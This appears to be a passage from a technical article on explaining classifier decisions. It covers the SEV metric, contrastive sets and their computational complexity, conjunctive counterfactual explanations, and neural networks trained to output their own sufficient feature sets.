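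### Choosing the reference

The follow-up, *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024), deals with the weaknesses of a single reference. Suppose a 21-year-old with three years of credit history learns that 15 years would have reversed the decision. This is a single change, but it would mean having had credit since age six.

The count also depends heavily on the reference. Moving the reference closer to the decision boundary raised the linear model's average SEV⁻ on FICO from 2.76 to 4.95, and about a third of the decisions then needed at least six changes.

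One remedy is to group the inputs of the other class into clusters and compare each applicant with the centre of the nearest cluster. On the income data, the largest change to a numerical feature was then typically 2.9 standard deviations, down from 22.6, while the average SEV⁻ rose only from 1.18 to 1.34. On FICO, clustering reduced the average SEV⁻ from 2.76 to 2.21. Sun and colleagues also tried shifting each reference slightly away from the decision boundary, which lowered the averages by at most another 0.2.

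For decision trees, the researchers let every leaf of the other class serve as a reference. SEV⁻ then equals the size of the smallest contrastive set, so it no longer depends on a choice of reference. They proved that it is 1 whenever the input's path includes a test whose other outcome leads straight to a leaf of the other class. Trees trained with three standard programs had average SEV⁻ values from 1.00 to 1.80 across seven datasets. The researchers then searched all the trees nearly as accurate as the best one. On every dataset, they found a tree with an average of 1.00 and an accuracy within about two points of the standard trees.

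### Few changes do not mean a short explanation

In the parity function, changing any one feature reverses the decision, so only fixing all the features guarantees that it stays the same. The instance and the reference get different classes, so they differ in an odd number of features. Copying the value of any one of these features from either input to the other flips the class, so both versions of SEV are 1 for every decision.

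Less contrived classifiers show the same gap. In the earlier linear model with 1,000 features, changing the feature with the largest weight reverses the "yes" for the all-ones input, but guaranteeing that "yes" requires holding 251 features fixed. The explanation of what would have to change can also be the longer one. An applicant who fails all of a bank's 20 checks has to change 20 features to get the loan, although any one failed check explains the rejection.

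A low SEV⁻ isn't evidence that the classifier follows a simple rule, either. Suppose it assigns each input's class by coin toss, and the instance and the reference differ in 500 of 1,000 features. The chance that none of the 500 single replacements reverses the decision is $2^{-500}$, so SEV⁻ is almost certainly 1. Yet an exact explanation of such a decision needs about 995 features.

If SEV⁻ = $k$, changing some $k$ features to the reference's values reverses the decision. The smallest contrastive set may have fewer than $k$ features, since other values might reverse the decision with fewer changes.

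SEV⁺ gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest explanation. A sufficient set has to preserve the class when the other features take the reference's values, so it can't have fewer than SEV⁺ features. The bound is informative mainly when SEV⁺ is high. On the MIMIC-III data, the average SEV⁺ was 4.3 for the linear model in the table and 5.3 for boosted trees, so their smallest explanations must average at least that many of the 14 features.

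The reference determines how tight this bound is. For a unanimous "yes" from 101 voters, the smallest explanation has 51 votes. SEV⁺ is also 51 if the reference is a unanimous "no", but it is 1 if the reference is a "no" with 50 votes in favour, because one more vote in favour changes the result.

This makes SEV⁺ a risky target for training. For linear models, Sun and colleagues prove that the volume of the region where SEV⁺ is at least 2 is proportional to

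$$\prod_j \left|\frac{g_r}{\beta_j}\right|,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ and $g_r$ is how far the reference's score is from the threshold. One of their training methods minimises this quantity. But a model can achieve that by moving the reference's score close to the threshold, where almost any change reverses its class. Their penalty for a misclassified reference does not prevent this, since it typically applies only once the reference's probability exceeds 0.45.

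### The cost of finding the fewest changes

Finding the smallest contrastive set is often easier than finding the smallest explanation, because a single altered input proves that the decision can change. The table compares the two problems for yes-or-no features.

| Model | Smallest contrastive set | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial | polynomial |
| Decision tree | polynomial | NP-complete |
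| Monotonic classifier | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Random forest, neural network | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |

For a linear model, we change the features with the largest drops first, until the total drop exceeds the margin. For a tree, we read the contrastive sets off its leaves and take the smallest.

Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that the problem is NP-complete for neural networks. A network can encode any logical formula, and reversing a "no" from such a network means finding an assignment that makes the formula true, so finding a contrastive set of any size is NP-hard. The same is true for random forests, because reversing a "no" from the forest that encoded the party guests means finding four guests who all know one another.

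For monotonic classifiers, the interpreter example applies here too. When every candidate is 1, getting a "no" requires setting at least one speaker of each language to 0, so the smallest set of candidates to change is a smallest team of interpreters.

SEV is also hard to compute for neural networks, even though the reference fixes the new values in advance. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) studies sets of features that preserve the class when all the others take fixed baseline values. With the reference as the baseline, the smallest such set has exactly SEV⁺ features. The paper proves that finding this set is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and that even approximating its size to within a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ is NP-hard for any $\varepsilon > 0$. With two classes, swapping the instance and the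 reference turns SEV⁺ into SEV⁻, so both results also hold for SEV⁻.

The general method is again to try every set of at most $k$ features, which takes about $n^k$ tests. FICO's 23 features form 2,047 sets of up to three features and 145,498 of up to six. Sun and colleagues searched this way, starting with the smallest sets. For boosted trees on most datasets, the typical search took a few hundredths of a second or less. On FICO they stopped at six changes, but 37% of the searches still took more than a second and the longest took 69 seconds.

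### Guaranteeing the new decision

A contrastive set guarantees a different class for only one altered input. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that paying off a debt would reverse the decision. By the time the applicant pays it off, they may be a year older and have a different income, in which case the bank's statement no longer applies.

In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev and colleagues propose **conjunctive counterfactual explanations**, which cover a whole region of inputs. Such an explanation names a set $\gamma$ of features to change, their new values $y_i$, and a set $\delta$ of features to keep, such that

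$$\forall x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in \gamma} x_i = y_i \ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{i \in \delta} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) \neq c.$$

Features outside the explanation can take any value. For the classifier $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee x_3$ and the instance (1,0,0), changing $x_2$ to 1 guarantees class 1 as long as $x_1$ stays at 1, whatever $x_3$ is. Changing $x_3$ to 1 guarantees class 1 whatever $x_1$ and $x_2$ are.

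The method for finding such an explanation has two stages:

1. Find a minimal contrastive set $\gamma$ and an input $y$ that differs from the instance only on $\gamma$ and gets another class.
2. Find a minimal explanation of the class that $y$ receives. The features in it that are not in $\gamma$ form $\delta$.

The second stage never needs to test the features in $\gamma$. As in the proof of Nisan's inequality, restoring the old value of any one of them brings back the original class, so every explanation of $y$ must include all of them. The complete guarantee therefore has the same length as a minimal explanation of the new decision. For parity, it consists of one feature to change and all the others to keep.

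Ignatiev and colleagues tested this on 3,755 decisions from 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features. They used boosted trees and small neural networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons.

| Average per decision | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Features to change | 1.97 | 2.06 |
| Features to keep | 8.24 | 20.58 |
| Minimal explanation of the original decision | 9.04 | 19.73 |
| Share of features free to vary | 58% | 17% |
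| Computing time | 2.1 s | 0.3 s |

The typical decision could be reversed with only one change, but its minimal explanation had about nine features for the trees and 20 for the networks. These minimal explanations are not necessarily the smallest possible, so the true gap may be narrower. In trained models, as in the theory, a decision can be easy to reverse even when it takes many features to guarantee it.

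For 22% of the network decisions, no feature was free to vary, so the guarantee covered a single input. This happened partly because the solver often chose an altered input very close to the decision boundary. Choosing one further inside the new class reduced the share to 12%.

The method suggested no more changes than DiCE in 87% of cases for the trees and 80% for the networks. But it did not always find the fewest possible changes. On promoters, a dataset of DNA sequences, it changed 6.1 features on average for the networks, while DiCE changed 4.2. For the trees, 23% of DiCE's suggestions included an unnecessary change, because a sufficient set for the new class left out a feature that DiCE had changed.

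Ignatiev and colleagues also tried listing all the altered inputs that differ from the instance in the fewest features. For 428 of the 3,755 decisions made by the trees, the listing did not finish within five minutes, and one completed list had 17,697 entries.

### Networks that output their own explanations

Training for a low SEV makes decisions easier to reverse. Bassan, Eliav and Gur instead train neural networks to output a small sufficient set along with each decision. The network outputs the class and a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. The features whose numbers reach a threshold form the proposed set $S$.

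Each training step runs the network twice. The first run produces the class and $S$. The second keeps the features in $S$, replaces the values of the others, and checks whether the class stays the same. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}.$$

The first term penalises wrong classes and the second penalises a different class in the second run. The third is the sum of all the feature numbers, which keeps the set small. Without it, the network could select every feature.

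The replacement values determine which kind of sufficiency the network learns:

- **Baseline:** every other feature takes a fixed value, such as black for a pixel.
- **Probabilistic:** the other features take random values.
- **Robust:** an attack algorithm searches for small changes to the other features that alter the class.

None of these gives the guarantee that an exact explanation does, because training only makes it likely that the proposed set is sufficient in the chosen sense. Even in the robust version, a failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful change exists within the radius.

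Bassan and colleagues report that, on image and text classification, the networks produced concise and faithful sets much faster than methods that explain a finished model, with comparable predictive performance. In their example from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Anchors gave a larger set. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (Bassan, Gur and colleagues, 2025) applies the probabilistic version to a network that predicts the next step in a process, such as handling a loan application. On four sets of company records, the network's explanations passed the sufficiency test more often than those from Anchors. Its accuracy did not fall and sometimes improved.

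The speed comes from producing the set in a single run instead of testing features one by one. The sets may be more faithful partly because the network was trained on partly replaced inputs, whereas an ordinary network may behave erratically on them.

However, a network could satisfy all three terms without giving a meaningful explanation. A digit reader trained with black as the baseline could learn to keep a single pixel, in a different position for each digit, and then recognise the digit from that position in the second run. This one-pixel set would pass the baseline test every time, but a person could not learn from it why the image looks like a 7.

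A verifier could restore the exact guarantee for some decisions by testing whether the proposed set is sufficient. This takes one test per decision instead of one per feature. If the set fails the test, the deletion algorithm is still available.
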